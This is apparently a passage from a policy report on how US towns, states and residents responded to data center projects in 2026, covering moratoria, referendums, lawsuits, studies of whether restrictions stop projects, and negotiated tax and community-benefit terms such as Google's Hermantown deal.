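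JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used about as much water as a large office building or less, while a few used far more. For those few, a yearly total may not show peak demand, which is the most expensive to supply. Evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when households are also watering their gardens, and a utility has to build enough capacity for that peak.

Many utilities base sewer charges on how much water a customer buys. A data center may ask for a discount because water that evaporates never reaches the sewer. To be fair, the discount must still require the company to pay for the pipes it uses and for treating the water it sends to the sewer, which contains concentrated minerals.

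There is no national study of water rates comparable to the one on electricity. The clearest warning comes from Mount Pleasant, where Foxconn used too little water for its bills to cover the cost of new waterworks, and the village had to pay the difference. A minimum water bill high enough to repay that cost would have put the risk on the company.

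## Do local restrictions stop projects?

Residents who don't trust a tariff or a contract to protect them often ask their local government to stop the project. Officials and voters have several ways to do that. Most work best before the developer has its permits, because a permit usually gives the developer *vested rights*, which protect it from later rule changes.

| Tool | What it does | Effect on a project already in permitting |
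|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Pauses new applications or permits, often for two months to a year | Often none, because of an exemption or vested rights |
| Zoning limit or ban | Prohibits data centers in some or all zones, or limits their size and location | None once the developer has vested rights |
| Conditional permit | Lets officials refuse a project or attach conditions | Strong until officials grant the permit |
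| Referendum | Lets voters overturn a decision or set rules for later ones | Can undo a rezoning, if state law allows the vote |
| Lawsuit | Asks a court to void an approval because of a legal mistake | Can void the approval, but officials may be able to grant it again |
| Voting officials out | Changes who makes later decisions | Little, unless the project still needs a vote |

Refusing a permit or a rezoning is the most direct way to block a project, and it stopped seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026.

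### What the law allows

State law determines whether a council can adopt a moratorium. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveyed all 50 states and found 13 with laws that expressly allow moratoria. Localities in Pennsylvania and Virginia can't adopt them. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County had no power to freeze development applications. Loudoun County therefore concluded that it could not lawfully pause data centers, and it ended by-right approval instead, so each new project needs a special exception.

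Where moratoria are legal, judges usually defer to the council's reasons for adopting one, so a developer has a better chance of winning by challenging the procedure. Many moratoria are vulnerable to such a challenge. Bommarito analysed 348 moratorium texts, including some for solar, wind and battery projects. Of these, 59 percent did not define what the council was pausing, and only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect. In some states, a court can strike down the whole moratorium if the council passed a resolution when the law requires an ordinance.

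### Birmingham's pause and the projects it spared

On March 3, 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for new or expanding data centers of 20 megawatts or more. City leaders stressed that it was not a ban, Bowser reported for The Birmingham Times. The pause did not apply to two projects already in permitting: an expansion by the developer DC BLOX and a multibillion-dollar data center that the AI cloud company Nebius planned in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood.

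Residents kept fighting the Nebius project, and well over a hundred went to a zoning board meeting about it later that month (WBHM, 2026). By June the project was under way, and Government Technology reported that neither the moratorium nor the city's new rules would apply to it unless Nebius expanded its plans.

The pause did lead to stricter rules for later projects. In June the council voted 6–3 for an ordinance with 20 requirements, including closed-loop cooling and a distance of 500 feet from residential districts, according to *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate* (Blevins, 2026). But the council dropped an earlier plan to require a public hearing for each project that met all the requirements. City officials feared that refusing such a project would look arbitrary in court. David Butler, who lives in Oxmoor Valley, complained that the next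 developer would file for a permit with "no hearing, no room like this one."

Other cities have made similar exceptions. Independence, Missouri, exempted another Nebius project from its moratorium. Charlotte, North Carolina, warned neighbors in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that construction on approved projects might continue during the city's pause. Bommarito found no exemptions in 77 percent of the texts he analyzed, but omitting an exemption doesn't necessarily stop a pending project, because state law may protect the developer.

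DC BLOX has had less success in Nashville, where it wants to build next to the zoo. It sued after the city's council paused permits for data centers, but in October 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the case (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). In early December the city's zoning appeals board decided that the project must follow Nashville's new data center rules, though DC BLOX can appeal in court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*). The board found that the company had no vested rights under the old zoning. DC BLOX kept the old rules in Birmingham, probably because its permits had got further there.

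A council that tries to stop a pending project also risks being sued. Lordstown, the Ohio village that lost its General Motors plant, faces a lawsuit from the developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center. The developer says that the village adopted a ban and then a moratorium after it had filed its plan under the old rules, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*

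### Referendums, lawsuits and elections

A referendum can affect an active project if the project still depends on the decision being put to voters. Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents collected enough signatures to put the rezonings on the November 2026 ballot, and voters rejected all four.

Other referendums only set rules for the future. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66 to 34 percent to require voter approval for large new tax increment districts. The measure restricts later projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*), and the $15 billion campus that had caused the dispute went ahead. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently in June with 88 percent of the vote, but the developer had already withdrawn its proposal.

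Many petitions never reach voters. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several that failed for legal or procedural reasons. A judge in Independence ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on the tax breaks for the Nebius project. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned for a vote on the city's data center ordinance because they thought it was too weak. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote, and the mayor noted that the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting.

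Lawsuits have had at least one big success. In March 2026 a court voided the zoning for the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, where Compass and QTS planned 37 data centers near a Civil War battlefield. Compass dropped out, and QTS appealed. A win based on a procedural mistake may not last, because officials can correct the mistake and vote again. In Stokes County, North Carolina, the developer reapplied within months.

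Elections work more slowly. Even when voters remove a project's supporters, as they did in Warrenton, Virginia, the new council generally can't cancel a project with vested rights. It can refuse the next permit or renegotiate an unfinished agreement, so an election matters most when a project still needs several approvals.

### What happened to restricted projects nationally

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, has made the most thorough attempt to measure whether restrictions stop projects. He matched 2,191 data center projects with 603 local restrictions from an updated version of Bommarito's dataset. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties, about 14 percent of U.S. counties, had adopted at least one restriction. They adopted 534 of the 603 restrictions in 2026. These totals are approximate because the dataset's compilers had flagged 234 of the restrictions for further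 checking.

More than half of the counties that adopted restrictions, 256 of 445, had no data center project on record. Officials there seem to have acted in case a developer arrived, perhaps after seeing disputes elsewhere.

Counties with a project on record were still much more likely to have a restriction (27 percent, against 10 percent of other counties). Those that acted after an announcement usually did so quickly, with 33 adopting their first restriction in the first six months and nine in the next six. In an average month, about 0.1 percent of counties adopt their first restriction. Miklian estimates that an announcement raised that monthly chance by 1.8 percentage points for the first six months and by half a point or less after that.

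To see whether early restrictions stopped construction, he examined 898 projects whose county and announcement month he knew. He called a restriction early if a local government in the same county adopted it in the month of the announcement or the five months after. By October 2026 the projects stood as follows:

| Status | Early restriction in the county | All other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
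| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Announced only | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |
| Total | 110 | 788 |

Most of the gap between 16 and 47 percent probably has nothing to do with the restrictions. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the unrestricted projects had years. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a construction start rate 16.8 points lower for restricted projects to one 2.0 points higher, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect or none.

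The higher cancellation rate has a similar problem. Of the 24 cancelled projects in counties with early restrictions, ten were cancelled before the restriction passed, six in the same month, and only eight clearly afterwards. Some of those eight may have failed because of problems with financing or a grid connection.

The study may also miss real effects. It matches projects and restrictions by county, but a city's moratorium doesn't apply outside the city, so some of the 110 projects were never under a restriction. The Nebius project in Independence counts as restricted even though the city exempted it. Errors like these tend to make restrictions look less effective than they are. The study also can't count projects that developers never announced because a county already had a restriction. Deterring such projects may be the main effect of restrictions in the 256 counties that acted without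 a recorded project.

Miklian claims more in his abstract and introduction than his estimates support. He writes that restrictions adopted in the first six months are more likely to halt construction than later ones, but he reports no direct comparison of the two. He also describes a strong spillover between neighboring counties, but in the body of the paper he calls his test of neighbors that share an opposition group inconclusive. That estimate is based on five adoptions, and its interval includes zero.

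### The surprising result on earlier opposition

Miklian found that restrictions worked best where residents had not already organised, the opposite of what he expected. Among the 110 projects with early restrictions, construction had started on 17 of the 71 in counties with recorded opposition before the vote, but on only one of the 39 in counties without any. After the same adjustments, the first group was about as likely to have broken ground as unrestricted projects, while the second was 20 percentage points less likely. The difference between the two groups is 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

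This doesn't mean that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to organise against, and also exempts the project from a moratorium on new applications. This explanation fits Birmingham well. A council that acts before anyone protests may also act before the developer has applied.

The records of opposition are also poor. When AI models checked a sample of 100 tracker records against their sources, they found full support for the named group in only seven and partial support in ten. Some of the counties without recorded opposition may still have had protests.

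### Does local news make a difference?

Residents with more local news are more likely to hear about a project early. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer. People had taken some action by then in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage and 9 of the 96 without it.

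Over the next five months, 11 of the 82 counties with early news coverage adopted restrictions, as did 10 of the 82 without it. Coverage seems to help residents take part in the decision, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes what the council does. Even in the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of an upcoming meeting or vote, residents typically had only 12 days' notice.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

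Miklian identified 42 ballot questions about data centers in the November 2026 elections, covering 39 jurisdictions and eight states. Voters sided against data centers on every question, approving all 29 proposals to restrict them, 26 of which were binding, and rejecting all 13 proposals to permit or support them. The winning side's share of the vote ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2 percent.

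Most of these places lean Republican. Miklian matched 38 of the 39 with 2024 presidential election results, and 29 of those had voted for Donald Trump. Almost 80 percent of voters chose the restrictive side in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, as did 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65 percent.

Other counts include one defeat for the restrictive side, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected a proposal for stricter reviews by 325 to 105. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports for Ballotpedia that the restrictive side won 40 of 41 contests. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, counts 45 measures with the same exception.

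Harwood's proposal covered large developments of every kind, which is probably why Miklian left it out. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the proposal would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor said the reviews would have been too expensive for a small city. Residents who supported the proposal blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). The vote is therefore weak evidence that Harwood residents support data centers.

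The places that voted are not typical of the country. Organisers are more likely to collect signatures where people are already angry, and Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). These results don't show how a town with no dispute would vote.

Still, choosing favorable places probably doesn't explain the whole result. The median of 77 percent is not far above the 70 percent of Americans who told Gallup they opposed local construction. Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. People voted yes to restrictions and no to permissions, so they weren't just voting no to questions they found confusing.

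Of the 27 restrictive measures that Bonatesta lists as approved, five were full bans and 12 were partial bans, so the 42 results were not all votes for a ban. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, only required hyperscale data center developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

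### States that pause projects and states that protect them

A state can do more than a county to stop data centers, but few states have tried. Maine's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have stopped permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exception for a project at a closed paper mill. She said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. In November, Maine voters approved three local pauses of six months each.

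New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 megawatts for up to one year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Some accounts describe it as a pause on construction, but a project that already has those permits could presumably go ahead.

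Some states have instead taken power from local governments. West Virginia forbids counties and cities to limit data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Other states make localities process permits faster or restrict their reasons for refusing one. These narrower laws can still matter a lot, because a shorter review gives a council less chance to negotiate or to learn from residents. South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law that allows local governments to ban data centers.

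Congress has done little so far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national pause on AI data centers above 20 megawatts, but few members of either party support it.

### The case against moratoria

The industry's main objection is lost revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Commercial Property Executive that a statewide moratorium would signal that a state was "closed for business" and send investment and jobs to its neighbors. The cost of a moratorium depends on whether the developer waits for it to end. The representative complex in the Georgia study would pay local governments about $27.8 million a year, so a six-month delay would postpone roughly $14 million. If the developer left, the community would lose all of these payments, though it would also avoid the noise and the new public costs.

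Developers care so much about speed that they may well leave. Breana Wheeler, who works for a green building certification company, said that from the industry's perspective a moratorium "might as well be a ban."

Another objection is that local restrictions push data centers to places with less power to resist. Local pauses don't reduce the demand for computing, and 86 percent of counties had no recorded restriction in October 2026. Commercial Property Executive reports that developers are increasingly looking at rural areas. Residents of counties with few news outlets tend to hear about projects later, and West Virginia's counties can't refuse them. If wealthy suburbs keep data centers out, the noise and generators could end up near people who have less time and money to fight them.

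It is unknown how often restrictions push developers elsewhere, because Miklian did not trace where they went afterward. The developer Tract moved only a short distance when it gave up its first site near Buckeye, Arizona. Rural places don't always accept projects. Hill County, Texas, for example, adopted the state's first data center moratorium in 2026.

The fact that a rejected data center may be built elsewhere is also a weak reason for a town to accept it, since the town's council answers to its own residents. It is a better argument for state or national rules, which would give poorer counties the same protection as rich ones.

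### Does a pause buy useful time?

Most councils that adopt a moratorium say they want time to write rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that local governments have mostly designed their moratoriums as pauses rather than bans. Lansing, Michigan, paused new data centers until January 2027. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu defended the delay by saying, "I prefer to not build the plane while I'm flying it" (Michigan Public, *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*, 2026).

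That is a good argument in a place whose zoning code doesn't mention data centers, where officials might otherwise have to treat a gigawatt campus like a warehouse. A pause can also give a council time to negotiate better terms, but it works only if officials use that time. Bommarito advises them to assign the work when they adopt the moratorium and start drafting permanent rules by its halfway point, partly because a judge may later ask what they accomplished.

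It is too early to know how many local governments will replace their pauses with permanent rules. Of the 603 restrictions in Miklian's data, 502 were still active in October 2026. Local governments had extended 46, replaced 30 and rescinded six, and another 19 had expired. Some of the replacements may have been new moratoria rather than permanent rules. Most of the pauses adopted in 2026 will expire in 2027, when councils will have to approve rules, extend the pauses or start accepting applications under the old code.

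## Do better terms win consent?

Councils that pause data centers often hope to negotiate better terms, and some developers now offer them before anyone asks. These developers promise to pay full property tax, cover their electricity costs or build something the town wants. In the best-documented case, a council gave its approval after the terms improved, but the organised opponents remained just as angry. There is hardly any evidence on how such offers affect everyone else's opinion.

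### What companies now offer

In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask for local property tax breaks on its data centers. It had previously accepted abatements in Ohio and Iowa, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Pledges Full Power Costs, No Tax Breaks*. The promise is one of five in Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). The others cover electricity prices, water, local jobs, and support for AI training and nonprofits.

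Microsoft's tax promise covers only local property tax, so the company can still use state sales tax exemptions, which can save a large campus hundreds of millions of dollars. The promise also applies only to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not to those where it rents computing capacity from other companies. Microsoft promises to publish water use figures for each region, so a town may still not learn how much its own data center uses.

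Microsoft's decision to stop signing non-disclosure agreements with local governments also covers existing agreements, according to its *Putting communities first*. The company will still try to keep trade secrets and security details out of public records where the law allows.

Other companies have mostly made promises about electricity, as in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Google says it will pay all the costs of its electric service in Pine Island, Minnesota, and give $50 million to a battery program run by the utility. It negotiated a property tax abatement in Pine Island but gave one up in Hermantown, also in Minnesota.

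Developers also offer cash and public amenities. Hoplamazian (2026) reports in *Want an Animal Shelter?* that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, which will get a waterfall and a lazy river. Compass paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Maryland's energy office has told counties to write "wish lists" for developers.

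These gifts can be much smaller than the tax breaks that accompany them. In Crook County, Oregon, where Prineville is, property tax exemptions for Meta and other companies cost local governments $29 million in 2024. Meta has given the county's schools roughly $2 million over a decade, according to AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026).

### Who can enforce the promises

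Microsoft's tax policy is a public statement, so the company can change it and a town has no contract to enforce. A promise becomes binding when the company accepts it in a development agreement, a permit or a utility contract. Usually only the government or utility that signed the agreement or issued the permit can then enforce the promise.

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or conduct to a host community. Neighbourhood groups signed some of the older ones, for stadiums and other city projects, and could enforce them in court themselves. They mostly don't have that role in data center agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, compares ten agreements in its guide *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), nine of which it obtained through public records requests. All ten are between developers and local governments, and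 only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is labelled a community benefits agreement.

Residents therefore depend on officials to enforce the terms, and officials may be reluctant, as New York's were with Tesla. Some agreements leave little to enforce. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, lists payments that the developer makes at its sole discretion, and the county can't ask a court to order the developer to carry it out.

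### Google in Hermantown, Minnesota

Officials in Hermantown, a small city next to Duluth, had discussed a data center for well over a year before residents learned the details in autumn 2025, according to MPR News' *After contentious zoning approval, Hermantown now delays controversial data center's permits* (2025). The city would say only that a Fortune 50 company was behind it. When Google's name came out in March 2026, opponents were unmoved, MPR News (2026) reported.

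The terms changed a lot over the following months:

| | Earlier terms | Terms approved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| City property tax break | 85% of new tax above $100,000 a year, up to $80 million | None |
| City tax revenue at full size | $448,000 a year | About $3 million a year |
| Buildings | Up to four, 50 feet tall | Three, at most 33 feet tall |

In return for the tax break, Google would have spent $130 million on infrastructure, and paid the schools $40 million over 28 years and the city $4.5 million over 20 years. The City of Hermantown's *Development Agreement & Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026), a presentation to the council, put the public's net gain at $115.7 million in today's money.

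That figure counts the full cost of extending utilities to Google's site as a public benefit. Without that benefit, the public would have been $14.3 million behind, since the tax break was worth $33.5 million and the cash payments $19.2 million. This leaves aside the tax Google would still have paid. The new utilities could serve other development, but their value to the public is surely less than their full cost. The city would have fared worst, because most of the cash was for the schools. The city's $4.5 million would have covered less than two years of the tax it was giving up once the project reached full size.

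The draft terms also required at least 100 full-time jobs across three phases, with yearly reports, according to the City of Hermantown's *Hermantown Data Center Tax Abatement* (2026). Google would have had to keep the jobs for five years, while each phase's abatement would have lasted 20 years. These conditions were tied to the tax break, so they may have been dropped with it. It is also unclear how much of the original package of payments remains.

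The council postponed its vote in May after about three hours of testimony, according to MPR News' *Hermantown tables vote on key agreements for contentious Google data center* (2026). City officials had argued that other communities would offer incentives if Hermantown didn't. Allison Hafften, a resident, said of the tax break, "It's not necessary to attract them here." Google dropped its request for the tax break in October and continued with the project, which suggests she was right. In *City Responds to Google Announcement Regarding Tax Abatement Agreement*, Wicklund (2026) wrote that the city was pleased Google had heard the community. But Google had already put a lot of work into the site by then and could still use Minnesota's sales tax exemption, so the case isn't a clean test of whether it needed the money.

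Other news also made it harder for Google's concessions to win support. Over the summer, someone leaked recordings of senior officials mocking the project's opponents, which intensified the opposition, according to MPR News' *Google launches a charm offensive in 2 Minnesota towns* (2026).

On October 26, about two weeks after Google gave up the tax break, protesters chanted for two hours and forced the council to postpone its vote. Union members also came to support the project, which would bring hundreds of construction jobs. The council met again on October 30, limited attendance to 85 people, and approved the project unanimously just before midnight. Most speakers opposed it, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

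One supporter, Eric Palmer, praised a $210 million agreement to pay for cleaning up the site if Google abandons it. Google had also agreed to monitor private wells nearby. But Richard Hilton, who opposed the project, told the council, "You've changed as little as possible to legally say that you listened."

He had a point about the size. The 2025 plan had up to four buildings of 300,000 square feet each, or up to 1.2 million square feet. The three approved buildings cover about 1.66 million, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but Google seems to have made the buildings lower and wider rather than shrinking the project.

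Opponents still have three lawsuits pending over the environmental review, the zoning change and the ownership of the land. Four days after the vote, incumbents in some Minnesota towns lost their seats because of the backlash, according to MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026).

It's hard to say whether the better terms changed any council votes. In May some members worried about approving agreements before the environmental review and two lawsuits were finished, so they might have accepted the original terms later.

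### Generous offers elsewhere

DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down QTS's data center despite a generous offer. The project had begun with months of private talks, so no one can know whether the village would have accepted the same terms from a developer that had been open from the start.

Pine Island accepted Google's terms, but that did not prevent a lawsuit. The city's abatement works as a rebate, so Google pays its tax first and the city never advances money, according to the City of Pine Island (2026). The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued for a more thorough environmental review, which neither the promise on electricity costs nor the $50 million addressed. In October 2026 the council approved a settlement that requires a new review under state supervision, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026).

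Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated more than $110 million from a developer for schools, parks, farmland preservation and other projects. The county can move the money between projects without the developer's permission. The developer also agreed to a noise limit of 55 decibels at the property line, instead of the 70 allowed by zoning, and to support a state law that would tax data center equipment.

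In return, the county agreed to freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction, so restricting the site later would breach the contract. Some residents had wanted a referendum on the area set aside for data centers, but Maryland's highest court blocked it. The Federation of American Scientists describes the water terms as extensively negotiated, but that doesn't show that voters would have approved the project.

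### Indiana turns against abatements

Some officials who approved large tax breaks now regret them. Randy Figg, a councilman in St. Joseph County, Indiana, voted in 2024 for an abatement package for Amazon's $11 billion campus near New Carlisle. Development officials had indicated that Amazon would leave without it. In *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*, Figg told Gerber (2026) that he now doubts Amazon would have left. The abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026 and will save Amazon billions over more than 30 years.

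Gerber reports that more Indiana cities and counties are questioning tax abatements. Governor Mike Braun, a Republican who supports data centers, said in November that data centers should not receive local tax breaks because the companies behind them are among the richest in the world. His objection doesn't cover the state's sales tax exemption, which costs Indiana a great deal.

Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, said many local officials didn't understand their bargaining power when data centers first arrived. They may have more of it now, because 36 of Indiana's 92 counties have a moratorium or a ban, which leaves developers fewer places to build in the state. One county's refusal can help another get a better deal. But developers can also look in other states, and Figg's county can't easily reopen a signed contract.

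### What a local government can put in a contract

A town has the most leverage before it approves the project. The contracts in the Federation of American Scientists' review, along with the Hermantown deal, include terms that respond to problems in earlier projects:

| Term | Example | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that don't depend on assessed value | St. Louis: $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in total | Foxconn's buildings in Mount Pleasant added far less taxable value than planned |
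| Disclosure of power and water use | St. Louis: yearly reports to the city | The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use private |
| Job reports with a penalty | Warrenton, Missouri: 35 jobs per phase averaging $100,000 a year, or higher payments | Officials in Gallatin could not get a clear count of Meta's jobs |
| Revenue checks with a penalty | St. Louis: damages if tax revenue falls below the yearly projection | A Gallatin councilman did not know where Meta's payments had gone |
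| Clawback | Marysville, Ohio: up to three years of tax, secured by a lien, if operations stop for over a year | New York had trouble enforcing its penalties against Tesla |
| Security for site clean-up | Hermantown: $210 million agreement | Foxconn left large buildings mostly unused |
| Limits on resale | Frederick County: the county must approve a buyer, who takes on the same duties | GM's Lordstown plant went to a startup that later went bankrupt |

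St. Louis was still negotiating some of its terms when the review came out. The clean-up terms are also untested. Several officials and others the group interviewed knew of no data center that had closed or been formally decommissioned.

A fixed payment protects a town when servers lose value, but it can cost the town money if the company keeps adding equipment. A safer contract would require the company to pay its ordinary tax or a guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher. Mount Pleasant's guarantee and New Albany's fees work partly like this. The town also needs security for the payment, because the company that signs may be a shell with no money. Lancaster's developers backed their $20 million in contributions with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if they don't.

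The community payment matters less than the tax terms. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund and rebate an estimated $529 million in property tax, so it gets about three cents for the fund for each dollar it rebates. St. Louis is due to receive slightly less in community payments, but its developer agreed not to seek any tax break, and the city projects $432 million in revenue over ten years. Officials who announce the fund without mentioning the rebate give residents a misleading idea of the deal.

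Resale terms vary just as much. In Marysville, the developer can transfer the agreement to the buyer of its assets without the city's approval, and is released from liability once it gives notice. Under such terms, a city could end up depending on a company with much less money than the one it negotiated with.

Binding job requirements are uncommon in these agreements, and the targets are low. The review claims that none of the agreements has such requirements, but it describes three that do. El Paso can cut its tax rebates if the developer misses a target of 50 jobs. Warrenton's developer would owe higher payments if it missed its target, and St. Louis would collect damages.

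A contract also can't replace good zoning. The same group reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, though it doesn't claim they are representative. Governments adopted or scheduled 33 of them in 2026. Fourteen were moratoria and 23 were zoning ordinances, many of which required a special permit for each data center. Officials told the group that an ordinance and a contract should reinforce each other. The ordinance applies to every developer, including one that refuses to negotiate, while the contract can cover promises specific to one project.

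### Guides for local officials

*How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) combines advice from 17 guides by governments, researchers and advocacy groups. It recommends outside audits after approval and reports of median wages, since a few managers' salaries can raise the average. It also points out that small fines don't work against companies worth billions, so a city should be able to increase penalties, up to revoking the permit.

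Some of this advice comes from groups that want fewer data centers. The AI Now Institute says its toolkit is meant to stop, slow and restrict their construction, and that rules on water or energy can also serve that purpose. A council that wants the project on better terms should check whether a suggested rule would make it impossible to build. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, has a guide for its towns, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote one to help local governments negotiate. The federation still recommends against tax breaks that a government can't renegotiate after five years. Developers would probably resist that, because their lenders want to know the tax bill much further ahead.

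### Do payments change minds?

No published poll or experiment seems to have offered people the same data center on different terms, so nobody can say with confidence how many residents would drop their opposition in exchange for full taxation, a quieter building or a payment. Hearings are a poor substitute for polls because the people who speak at them tend to feel strongly already. No poll compared opinion in Hermantown before and after Google's concessions.

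Money probably has a limited effect. Of the ten agreements in the federation's review, nine have terms on tax and eight on financial contributions, but only five cover noise, which neighbours often complain about. Lancaster's agreement has no decibel limit and lets the city complain about noise only once every two years. Several opponents in Hermantown said they might accept a data center somewhere else, so paying more tax would not have met their objection to the site. Officials also told the federation that complaints about specific problems had recently given way to opposition to any data center.

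Some terms address the neighbours' losses more directly. In Festus, Missouri, a buyout program lets owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site sell if they choose. That could help the people with the most to lose, but Schlauch and Greenhill found that home prices fell as far as three miles from large data centers, so most of the affected owners would get nothing from a buyout like this.

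Other opponents object to the payments themselves. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint has offered each household $10,000 if the company wins permission to build a data center for Amazon. Some residents call the offer a "bribe," Hoplamazian reports. The offer is public and goes to everyone, so it is quite different from secretly paying an official. Unlike a new animal shelter, it also gives money to people who would hear the noise. But because the payment depends on approval, it gives households far from the site a reason to outvote the few who live beside it. Those neighbors might fairly ask for a larger share.

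The best-known experiment on this question concerns nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a waste repository there. About 51 percent said yes. When the same people were asked again, with a yearly payment offered to every resident, about 25 percent said yes. The researchers concluded that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty.

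That result may not carry over to data centers. A country has to put its nuclear waste somewhere, but few people feel a duty to host a building for Google or Amazon, so there is less goodwill to lose by offering payment. Payment might even persuade people who object mainly because a rich company would profit at their expense. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a bigger offer always wins more support.
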